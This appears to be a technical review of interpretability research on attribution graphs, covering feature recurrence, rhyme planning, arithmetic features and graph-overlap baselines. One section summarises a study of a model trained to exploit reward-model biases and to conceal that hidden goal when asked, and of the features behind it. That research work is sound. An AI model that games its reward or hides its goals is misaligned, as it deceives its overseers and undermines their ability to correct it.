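The researchers found several of the same "known" features on a third prompt, which asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Haiku named a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known" features were only weakly active, but strongly inhibiting them eventually made Haiku refuse. Familiarity with the name was apparently enough to weaken the model's default refusal.

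These circuits are only part of the mechanism. The interventions needed activations far above those on the original prompts, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question.

Presence rates can also miss features that are active by default. A fully suppressed feature has no node, so the graphs of a hundred correct answers might contain no "can't answer" features, even if the model had to suppress them every time. To study the suppression, Lindsey and colleagues focused their Jordan graph on the "can't answer" features instead of the word "Basketball".

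### Addition features in citations and tables

To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. The last-digit path includes a "lookup table" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes features for a sum ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose one feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from separate inputs for the two numbers. If $g(x)$ is the input from the first number and $h(y)$ the input from the second, the total is $f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$, and therefore

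$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If both totals on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. Lookup features avoid this problem by first recognising particular combinations, which later features can then group together. This suggests that any prompt requiring addition will need similar features.

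Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active on texts without a plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. Volume 1 is from 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number.

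The graph for the citation contained five recognisable features from the simple arithmetic graphs, along with features for when the journal began. Replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digits of 6 + 9 and 9 + 9. This is stronger evidence than a shared label, because features from the same dictionary appear in both kinds of graph and one of them affects the result as expected. However, the researchers started with a known feature and looked through texts that activate it. This shows the range of texts in which the feature is active, but not how often it would appear in graphs of randomly chosen prompts.

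A recurring feature doesn't always have the same effect. Haiku completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would in a simple sum, but they also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second route. In the state-capital graphs, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for naming the capital but could be crucial on a legal question.

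### A feature active in every dialogue

Among these case studies, features recur most often in a model that researchers deliberately gave a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate system that scores responses. A biased reward model scores some responses higher than they deserve. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and held others back as a test. The model began to exploit the held-back biases too. Training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it concealed its goal when asked.

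Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. The CLT's training data included the fictional documents but no dialogues. In ordinary text, one of the CLT's features responded almost exclusively to passages about the study or the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each once as the opening of a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant" and once without that format.

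The feature was active in all 100 dialogues, whatever their subject, but in only one of the unformatted prompts. That prompt asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerned poems. Five related features were each active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and at most 3% of the unformatted prompts. Lindsey and colleagues think the later training tied the idea of the biases to the Assistant character.

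They traced three biased responses:

- **A poem about the poem.** One held-back bias favoured poems that end with a verse about themselves. Asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote one and then added a rhyme about the task. The bias features and a group of poetry features jointly promoted features for adding something to a finished text. Inhibiting the bias features cut the probability of this "meta-poem" ending from about 48% to about 12%.
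- **Advice after a list of law schools.** In 50 sampled continuations, the model told the user to call 911 in 42% of cases, which was a held-back bias, and to vote in 56%, which was a trained one. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these to 6% and 0%.
- **Chocolate in soup.** Another trained bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model named it as the best ingredient for a soup. The path through the bias features was quite weak. Ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, promoted chocolate more strongly. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

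The 100% figure measures activity, not presence in pruned graphs. The bias features were important to the added verse but much less important to the chocolate answer, and pruning might remove them from the graph for a question unrelated to any bias. All three graphs also came from responses that showed a bias. The case shows that training can make one feature active in every dialogue, but not how often this happens in models not trained to have a hidden goal.

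### Words chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, much of the important activity was on the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" promoted "rabbit" and "habit" features there, and these promoted "say rabbit" features just before the final word. The researchers had expected the graph to show the model choosing the rhyme at the last moment, from features for sound and meaning.

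Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Haiku to end the line with "habit" and to change the words leading up to it. The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and activated a "green" feature, trying each token position in turn. This intervention affected the last word only when applied at the line break. The same "rabbit" features appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted features for comparisons, so the planned word influenced the earlier wording as well as the ending.

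In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the "rabbit" or "green" feature made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the CLT may lack features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned.

The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings. It is a feature for a word, and it counts as part of a plan only because it is active before the line begins. It may be the position that recurs across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information at line breaks, full stops and other punctuation, such as "harmful request" features on the line breaks after a user's message.

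### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, requires a model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to produce earlier words that allow the planned word to follow. An "Austin" feature on the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, since a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

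The researchers traced five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with per-layer transcoders of 163,840 features each. In the simplest tasks, a short function word had to agree with the word after it. They tested the choice between "a" and "an" with 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is" (an accountant), and 105 of them needed "an". Another 360 prompts asked how many animals remained after some had left, so "is" was correct only before "1".

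| Parameters | Choosing "an" | Choosing "is" | Active planning features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always chose "a" | Mostly failed | Very few |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance | Many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
| 8 billion | Sometimes | Always | Many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many whether correct or wrong |

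The small models gave the right number on the animal task but failed because they used the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

To test the planning features, Hanna and Ameisen switched them off where a model had produced the correct article and multiplied them by five where it had produced the wrong one. Switching them off made "an" less likely and boosting them made it more likely, while "a" hardly changed. The model can produce "a" without planning, so almost all the evidence of planning comes from "an". Boosting random features didn't help. The effects became much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, which suggests that the "accountant" feature acts largely through "say a/an" features and not directly on the output.

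A Spanish version, which required choosing "el" or "la", was less successful. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active. Those that were active responded to the English word for the answer, although English nouns have no grammatical gender.

On couplets, the models met the first condition but showed little sign of meeting the second. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Most of the graphs show the models planning little until near the end of the line, when they retrieve the sound they need.

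A few graphs from the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, suggest that it plans over a short phrase. For example, a "say night" feature is active before "in the night". When the researchers amplified features like this in the middle of simple stories, only about 10% of the model's outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the wording before it.

### Does the line-break pattern appear in other models?

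Tests on other open models have mostly failed to reproduce the pattern found in Haiku. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The model ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but suppressing the "habit" features didn't change the words before the rhyme, and the researchers found no evidence of planning.

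*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) applied public CLTs to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Features that pointed towards the coming rhyme were about as common in the middle of a line as on the line break. Activating a rhyme word's feature on the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, but the intervention didn't redirect their rhymes.

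Jacopin chose features by the tokens they promote, without attribution graphs, so the search could have missed the features that matter. A further test on Gemma-2-2B used no transcoders. Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

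Model size alone isn't a sufficient explanation. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three model families at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Replacing its state at the line break produced the substituted rhyme up to 63% of the time, while the same intervention did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line. A rhyme feature at the line break could therefore recur across many graphs and still have little influence on the rhyme.

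Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar division in 23 open models. They changed the rhyme by adding a vector to the model's activity at one position. This worked at the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break the effect was pronounced only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues are more confident than Hanna and Ameisen that small models plan backwards. When they removed the first line and the final word of the second, every model filled in a final word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words carried some information about the rhyme, even in models with about a billion parameters.

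### One planning feature or many?

The features identified suggest that the same role recurs across prompts, but a different feature fills it each time. "Rabbit", "accountant" and "1" each have their own features, which seem to represent the word or number wherever it occurs. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models don't use one circuit for all planning, but their successful cases share a pattern in which a feature for the planned word activates other features that shape the text before that word.

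This is weaker evidence against a general planning feature than it might appear, because Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search for planning features would have missed one. The search selected features that promoted the planned word or often responded to texts containing it, and a feature meaning "a later word is already settled" would favour no particular word.

Features further along the path may recur in more graphs. In Chinese, a counted noun needs a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten Chinese prompts, Hanna and Ameisen found features for planned nouns such as "bird" and "painting". Features that promote measure words in general were common, but features for a specific measure word were often missing. The "say a/an" features could likewise serve many nouns. Across a hundred graphs, each with a different profession, an "accountant" feature should have a presence rate of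 around 1%, while a "say an" feature might appear wherever the word after the article begins with a vowel sound.

Even the later steps don't seem to be common to all planning. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads, which move information between positions, carry the rhyme from the first line into the second. In four couplets, restoring the activity of these two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of changing the rhyme. The same heads contributed little when the model chose "a" or "an" to suit a coming answer, where a different head seemed to matter.

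## How much do the graphs of different prompts overlap?

Attribution graphs overlap much more when their prompts share a template. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs for pairs of questions about state capitals have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.47, while graphs for true-or-false statements and for multi-step questions overlap by less than 0.07. The studies match features by dictionary index rather than by label, but most of their prompts come from a handful of fixed templates, so it is hard to tell whether shared features reflect shared reasoning or just shared words.

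### Why beating chance is easy

Suppose two graphs contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ features drawn at random from a dictionary of $N$. Each feature in one graph has a chance of $n_2/N$ of being in the other, so the expected number of shared features is

$$E = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}$$

The public CLT that Birardi and Paulo used for Gemma-2-2B has about 2.5 million features. Two random graphs of 300 features each would therefore share 0.036 features on average. About one pair in 28 would share one feature, and fewer than one in a thousand would share two. Almost any two real graphs will share more features than random graphs would.

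Real features are not equally common. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes a few features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Two French prompts on unrelated subjects would probably both activate them. If feature $f$ has a presence rate of $p_f$ across unrelated prompts, a fairer estimate of chance overlap is

$$E = \sum_f p_f^2$$

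Suppose a dictionary has 200 common features that each appear in half of all graphs, and a typical graph contains 100 of these and 200 rare ones. The graphs of two unrelated prompts would share about 50 features (200 × 0.5²), roughly 1,400 times the estimate of 0.036. Their Jaccard overlap would be 50/550, or 0.09.

Shared wording raises the overlap further. In these models, activity at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with Oakland therefore activate exactly the same features, at the same strengths, on their first six words. Pruning can still keep different features from those words in each graph, because a feature's influence also depends on later tokens. The final "is" adds more shared features, since many features in the earliest layers respond mainly to a single token.

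### Prompts that differ by one name

Birardi and Paulo compared graphs within four prompt templates. The answer to each prompt was the capital of the state containing a city, the founder of the company behind a product, the author of a book with a given character, or the first name of a painter. They kept the features that made up 95% of cumulative influence, usually 200 to 700 per graph.

They also labelled each feature by its responses to a few test prompts, for use in experiments that swap one entity for another. Their "scaffold" is the set of features that appear in two graphs and have the same label in both.

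| Template | Pairs of graphs | Jaccard overlap, all layers | Early layers | Late layers | Scaffold's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 1,225 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 53% |
| Company founders | 91 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 42% |
| Book authors | 210 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 25% |
| Painters' first names | 66 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 36% |

The Jaccard figures seem to compare different entities, although the paper presents them as a comparison of different phrasings. There are 1,225 pairs, which is exactly the number that fifty states, for example, would make.

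The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features. Another 55 appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Of the shared features, 119 have the same label in both graphs and account for about half of the influence in each. The other 29 have different labels and account for another 12% to 14%. Together, the shared features account for about 63% of the influence in each graph.

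Most of the 29 features changed labels in a predictable way. Fifteen went from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", and four from "Texas" to "California". A single feature can't specifically mean both Austin and Sacramento, so it may promote capitals in general, or respond to the position just before an answer, and take its label from whichever answer comes next. Leaving these features out because their labels differ would understate how much the graphs share.

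Birardi and Paulo warn that the Dallas and Oakland graphs overlap more than about 93% of state pairs do, and that the averages are 10 to 15 percentage points lower. The Jaccard figures roughly fit this, but the influence figures don't, because the scaffold's average share of influence across all state pairs is 53%, slightly higher than in the Dallas and Oakland graphs.

Most of the scaffold seems to come from the prompt template. Birardi and Paulo describe the scaffold as mainly features for linking verbs, prepositions and the task. In the state-capital graphs, it accounts for 75% of the influence in the first six layers but only 16% from layer 16 onwards, where the model selects a particular answer. In the book-author graphs, its share from layer 16 onwards is 4%.

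Overlap was higher than chance in all four domains (permutation test, p < 0.001), but this would be true even if the template explained all of it. Identical opening words can't be the whole explanation, because then templates that put the name near the end should overlap most. The state-capital template does have the highest overlap, but the painter template also ends with the name of the painting and has the lowest of the four.

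### One instruction, many facts

Mao and colleagues varied more of the prompt while keeping the instruction fixed. They traced three operations of mem0, an open-source memory system for AI agents. "Write" extracts a fact from a conversation, "Manage" decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and "Read" answers a question from stored facts. They made 200 graphs per operation in each of several Qwen-3 models, using per-layer transcoders and pruning thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

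They then counted how often each feature ranked among the top 20 in a graph. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the median feature did so in only one graph, while the ten most frequent features each did so in at least 76. Mao and colleagues call a cluster of the recurring features a "hub", based on how often the features recur rather than how many connections they have.

For the Write operation, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.276 between prompts from the same category and 0.153 between prompts from different categories. The 0.153 is a useful baseline because it includes everything the prompts share regardless of category, such as the identical instruction, the output format and common features. Similar content adds about 0.12, although conversations in the same category probably also share vocabulary.

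Changing the operation removes much of the overlap. Mao and colleagues compared the 30 most recurrent features for each operation:

| Qwen-3 model | Shared by Write and Read | Shared by Write and Manage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| 4 billion | 8 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| 8 billion | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 14 billion | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The counts follow from the Jaccard values in the paper. The difference in overlap makes sense because Write and Read both produce content from a text, while Manage picks one of four actions. Features common to all prompts should be easiest to find in these lists, which contain the most recurrent features. Write and Manage share none in the largest model, which is evidence against a large set of features that dominates every graph.

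Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with A-MEM, a memory system that stores facts in a different format. Feature 145627 of layer 34 in the 8-billion-parameter model is one of the better examples of a feature that recurs under different instructions. It ranked second for Write under mem0 and in the top five for all three operations under A-MEM.

The wider comparison is harder to interpret because the overlap is highest where the prompts' wording is most similar. The two systems shared 13 of their top 30 features for Read but only five for Write. Their Read prompts are nearly identical, since both ask for a concise answer grounded in the provided memories and end with the same opening for the answer. Their Write prompts have different instructions and ask for different kinds of output.

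### Graphs traced from a concept

A model can recognise something without mentioning it. It might detect that a quotation is toxic, for example, and then continue with a neutral word. To study this kind of recognition, Palit and colleagues trace their graphs back from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's internal activity. They average the residual stream over examples with the concept and over examples without it, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, $\theta$, and the probe's score at layer $\ell$ is

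$$S = \theta^{\top} x^{\ell}$$

They trained probes in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B for four concepts, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples of each:

- For toxicity, they used toxic sentences paired with detoxified versions.
- For sentiment, they used positive and negative film reviews.
- For reasoning, they used questions that require several facts, compared with questions that require one.
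- For truthfulness, they used true and false statements, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo".

They read each probe at the layer where the concept's score rises most steeply. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness, with accuracies of 80% to 90%. They then traced 100 prompts per concept with public CLTs, using the same thresholds as Mao and colleagues.

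To find the features that mattered most, the researchers predicted the probe's score on each prompt based on which features were present. The most predictive features appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature. They take this as evidence that the graphs share a stable core.

Much of that ratio may come from how they chose the features. They selected the predictors from a list of strongly active features, using the same 100 prompts. A feature that appears in one or two graphs can't explain much of the variation across 100 prompts, so the best predictors were likely to be more common than average. Recurrence is also so uneven that almost any group of prominent features would recur more often than a typical feature. In Mao and colleagues' data, the top ten features recurred at least 76 times as often as the median feature.

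The random feature can't have come from the whole dictionary either. The toxicity graphs have about 360 nodes. Even with only 400,000 features in the dictionary, a random one would appear in about 0.09% of graphs, and 21 times that is under 2%. But some of the predictors appear in about half the graphs or more. The comparison must therefore use a smaller pool, perhaps the features that appear in at least one graph, and the ratio depends heavily on the choice of pool.

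The individual counts are more informative:

| Concept | Feature | Graphs containing it | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Layer 0, 8116 | About half | Insults about mental capacity |
| Toxicity | Layer 0, 4345 | About half | Expletives and slurs |
| Sentiment | Layer 0, 4345 | 87 of 100 | The style of film reviews |
| Reasoning | Layer 11, 9661 | 71 | Choices such as "formal or casual" |
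| Truthfulness | Layer 1, 3007 | 49 of 100 | Proper names and academic institutions |

The most common feature in the sentiment graphs was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it indicates that the text is a film review but not whether the reviewer liked it. The reasoning feature did not appear in any of the graphs for single-fact questions, but it seems to detect how a question is phrased rather than the reasoning needed to answer it. In both cases, the feature recurs because the prompts come from the same dataset.

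Feature 4345 of layer 0 appears in the table twice, with two different descriptions. A feature present in 87% of film reviews can't be specific to slurs. It may respond to strongly worded opinions in general, or to several unrelated things. Someone who had seen only the toxicity graphs would have taken it for a toxicity feature.

Other truthfulness features were much less common. Three from layer 9 each appeared in only 14 to 21 of the 100 graphs but shifted the predicted score sharply when present. A feature can therefore matter to a concept without appearing in the graphs of most prompts about it.

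### Concentrated graphs and recurring features

Palit and colleagues also tested whether a graph's structure is related to its probe's accuracy. They made graphs for probes at every layer and averaged 35 structural measures for each combination of concept and layer. A model trained on these averages predicted the probes' accuracy on held-out combinations with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In Gemma, the more accurate toxicity and sentiment probes had graphs in which influence was more concentrated in a few nodes. The difference was not statistically significant for reasoning or truthfulness. Toxicity and sentiment also had the top predictors that recurred most reliably. This makes sense if a few strong features account for most of the influence on every prompt, but four concepts are too few to establish a link between concentration and recurrence.

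Layer depth probably explains part of the result. With each concept's average accuracy subtracted, a baseline using only the layer number reached a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the graph measures. In Llama-3.2-1B, the adjusted correlation for the graph measures was only 0.34, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Two graphs of the same prompt

A graph's features also depend on where the tracing starts. Palit and colleagues traced the same prompts once from the probe's score and once from the next token. For toxicity, an average of about 190 nodes appeared only in the probe graph, 347 only in the token graph, and 166 in both, which gives a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.24. The overlap is 0.23 for sentiment and reasoning and 0.29 for truthfulness. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore overlap less than graphs of two different prompts about state capitals, although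 the first overlap is measured in nodes and the second in features.

They then switched off each group of nodes on 50 prompts per concept. The table shows the probe's average score in Gemma after each intervention and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only nodes off | Token-only nodes off | Shared nodes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
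| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Switching off the probe-only nodes changed the score but usually not the next token, while switching off the token-only nodes did the reverse. Palit and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising a concept and choosing a word use separate mechanisms. Switching off the shared nodes affected both, most of all for truthfulness.

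Part of this separation follows from the probe's position. The truthfulness probe reads the model at layer 14, so switching off features in the 11 later layers can't change its score, and any of those features in the token graph are necessarily token-only. The toxicity result is stronger evidence, because only three layers come after that probe. The probe-only results don't have this problem. Those nodes come early enough to affect the next token, but they mostly didn't.

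A feature's presence rate applies only to the kind of target the graphs were traced from. For example, a feature could appear in every toxicity graph traced from a probe and in none of the graphs that explain the model's next word.

### Can different circuits do the same job?

Two graphs may overlap little even when the model is doing the same thing. Palit and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) as showing that several structurally distinct circuits can perform the same task. If so, two searches could return different features for the same behaviour.

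Palit and colleagues say their results replicate this finding, because their graphs vary between prompts while sharing a core. But the graphs for two insults may differ simply because the insults use different words. To show that several circuits can do the same job, researchers would need to find separate sets of features that can each produce the same output for the same prompt.

A feature's presence rate can understate how often the model performs the step that the feature contributes to. If a model can reach an answer through either of two sets of features, each set might appear in only half of the graphs, even though the model performs the same step every time. Adding up the presence rates of features with the same role would reveal this, but it depends on feature labels, which are less reliable than feature indices.

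### Overlap between languages

Translations are a good test of recurrence because they keep the meaning and change the words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* covers small models trained on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with a CLT for each model. The researchers traced prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in all five languages and grouped the features by hand.

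To measure how multilingual a feature is, they recorded how its activity was divided between languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$, its score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

rescaled to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. The graphs followed the same pattern, with multilingual groups in the middle and language-specific groups near the input and output. Graphs for predicting prepositions were an exception and stayed mostly language-specific.

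This suggests that translated prompts can share features for meaning even when they share no words. But a multilingual score only shows that a feature is active in several languages, which doesn't mean it appears in the graphs of both translations. Computing the Jaccard overlap between the graphs of each prompt and its translation, layer by layer, would show how many features they share.

The paper's overlap percentages compare the sets of frequent features associated with each language. They come from feature activity across a large body of text, not from graphs. When English made up 20% of the training data, the other languages' sets overlapped with the English set by about 77%, and with each other by about 89%. When English made up 90%, the overlap with English rose to about 84%.

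These percentages don't fit the paper's definition. A feature counts as French only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. It could also count as German only if the other half were all German, so the French and German sets should barely overlap. The paper may use a looser rule in practice, such as counting any feature that is frequent in a language. In that case, the high overlap could mean only that some features are frequent across languages.

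### Better baselines

The most useful comparison would be with equally common features. For each recurring feature, researchers could pick several others from the same layer that are active on a similar fraction of ordinary text, and count how many graphs contain them. If a "capital" feature appears in 60% of state-capital graphs and its matches appear in 5%, it is related to the task. If the matches appear in 55%, it is probably just a common feature. Researchers should measure how often features are active on text unrelated to the prompts, or the baseline will include the effect being tested.

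Researchers could separate the effects of wording and content by varying them independently. In an invented example, graphs with the same template but different cities overlap by 0.45, graphs about the same city with different wording overlap by 0.20, and graphs that differ in both overlap by 0.05. Sharing a template would then add 0.40 to the overlap, and sharing a city would add 0.15. Birardi and Paulo already have most of the prompts needed for this comparison, because they wrote five differently worded prompts for each entity. They found that a feature's activation pattern was very stable across the wordings, but this doesn't show how many features the graphs shared.

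Researchers should also choose recurring features on one set of prompts and count them on another. Mao and colleagues did this when they counted their late-layer cluster in held-out graphs. Using separate sets removes the bias that comes from picking features because they happened to recur, but it doesn't remove the effect of the template, which is the same in both sets.

### Does anything recur across unrelated prompts?

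None of these studies used a wide enough range of unrelated prompts to answer this question. Birardi and Paulo used four templates, Mao and colleagues used three operations in two memory systems, and Palit and colleagues used four concepts, each with its own style of text. The multilingual statistics cover much more varied text, but they measure feature activity rather than overlap between graphs. Lindsey and colleagues also measured activity when they found a feature that was always active in 100 dialogues, and their model had been trained to have a hidden goal.

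The closest evidence comes from Palit and colleagues' comparison of truthfulness and reasoning graphs, whose prompts differ in both wording and task. The average overlap did not exceed 0.07 at any combination of layers. In the final layers, a pair of graphs shared at most about 40 features, compared with about 460 found only in the reasoning graph and 250 only in the truthfulness graph. Random draws from the dictionary would give far fewer than 40 shared features, but the earlier example of 200 common features would produce at least as many.

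Researchers could test this directly by sampling random passages from a broad collection of text, tracing the next token at a random point in each, and reporting every feature's presence rate. With only 300 graphs, a feature with a true presence rate of 1% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and researchers could estimate a rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. Mao and colleagues traced 200 graphs for every operation in every model, so a study of this size is already practical.

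## Do attribution graphs have hubs?

Some nodes in attribution graphs have far more edges than others, but researchers haven't yet shown that these nodes have more edges than their position in the graph would explain. No published study appears to report the degree distribution across a large set of CLT graphs. The best candidates for hubs come from the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

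### Why some nodes have many edges anyway

Output nodes and embeddings have high degrees because they are at the two ends of the graph. A ten-token prompt has only ten embeddings, and the first can affect features at every layer and position. Ranking all nodes together by degree would therefore put embeddings and output nodes near the top in most graphs.

Location also matters for features. Suppose a graph has $L$ layers and $T$ token positions, with $n$ active features at each layer and position. Because edges never run backwards, the maximum number of feature targets for a feature at layer $\ell$ and position $c$ is

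$$n\,(L-\ell)\,(T-c+1)$$

The maximum number of features that can send edges to it is $n(\ell-1)c$. With 18 layers, ten tokens and five features at each point, the limits are very uneven:

| Location of the feature | Possible feature targets | Possible feature sources |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 850 | 0 |
| Layer 9, position 5 | 270 | 200 |
| Layer 17, position 10 | 5 | 800 |

Out-degree alone can make an early-layer feature look like a hub because it has more possible targets. For example, a first-layer feature with 100 outgoing edges reaches about an eighth of its possible targets, while a layer-17 feature with five edges reaches all of its own. Pruning also changes the edge counts, because it keeps more of the edges into influential nodes.

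Cross-layer transcoders can raise degrees further. A CLT feature writes something new at each later layer, which gives it more chances to match a target's template. It can also replace several per-layer features. If seven "Copenhagen" features in a PLT graph each have ten outgoing edges to features about other things, a single CLT feature that replaces them could have up to 70. This replacement shortens paths and raises degrees without any change in the model. The effect varies by feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly through the last layer, and most fall in between.

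Repetition across positions has a similar effect on edge counts per feature. A feature active at eight positions, with ten outgoing edges at each, has 80 edges, but only ten distinct connections if those edges all lead to the same ten features. Grouping features into supernodes also adds their edges together. In the diagram for the acronym "DAG", one supernode contains six features and another contains one, so the number of connections to each box partly depends on how a person drew the diagram.

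A high degree in one graph can be ordinary in another. Ameisen and colleagues describe a typical pruned graph as having hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so even an average node may have dozens of edges. Mazur and colleagues published node and edge counts for their 86 graphs of an image generator, but not the degrees. Dividing the median number of edges by the median number of nodes gives about 53 outgoing edges per node for image-stream targets and 124 for text-stream targets. A node with 100 outgoing edges would therefore have nearly twice the average in an image-stream graph but less than the average in a text-stream graph.

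### A fair comparison

To show that a node is a hub, researchers need to compare it with its peers, meaning nodes of the same type at the same layer and position. If $d(v)$ is the degree of node $v$ and $P(v)$ is its set of peers, the unweighted comparison is

$$R_{\text{degree}}(v) = \frac{d(v)}{\text{mean of } d(u) \text{ over } u \in P(v)}$$

The weighted comparison replaces the number of outgoing edges with their strength. Using $\bar{A}_{tv}$ for the share of target $t$'s input that comes from $v$, it is

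$$R_{\text{weight}}(v) = \frac{\sum_t \bar{A}_{tv}}{\text{mean of } \sum_t \bar{A}_{tu} \text{ over } u \in P(v)}$$

For incoming edges, the weighted version has to use the raw edge weights, because the shares entering any node always add up to 1.

In an invented example, an early feature has 60 outgoing edges and its peers average 55, while a late feature has 12 and its peers average three. The ratio of a feature's edge count to its peers' average is about 1.1 for the early feature and 4 for the late one, so the late feature is the better hub candidate despite having a fifth as many edges. If each of the late feature's edges also supplies 10% of a target's input, compared with 1% for its peers' edges, its weighted ratio is 40.

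A single graph often has too few peers for a reliable average. If five features are active at each layer and position, each feature has only four peers. Researchers could pool peers from many graphs, matching them by how far through the prompt they occur. They should also match features by activation, because doubling a feature's activation doubles the strength of all its outgoing edges, so more of them will survive any cutoff. A strongly active feature could therefore have many surviving edges without unusual weights.

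*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a version of Birardi and Paulo's paper, tests the effect of changing a set of features, using as a control a random set with the same number of features in each layer. A set matched in this way could also provide a baseline for degree.

Even when a node is compared with good peers, the choice of cutoff can determine whether it counts as a hub. *Identifying hubs in directed networks* (2023) compares four criteria on artificial networks of 1,000 and 100,000 nodes. On one type of network, two of the criteria classified a substantial fraction of nodes as hubs, another classified about 10%, and the strictest classified none. When the in-degrees followed a power law, in which a few nodes have extremely high values, the strictest criterion classified about 10% of nodes as hubs. Publishing the whole distribution would let readers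 see whether a few nodes have much higher values than the rest or whether the cutoff falls at an arbitrary point on a smooth curve.

### Degree in graphs of reasoning steps

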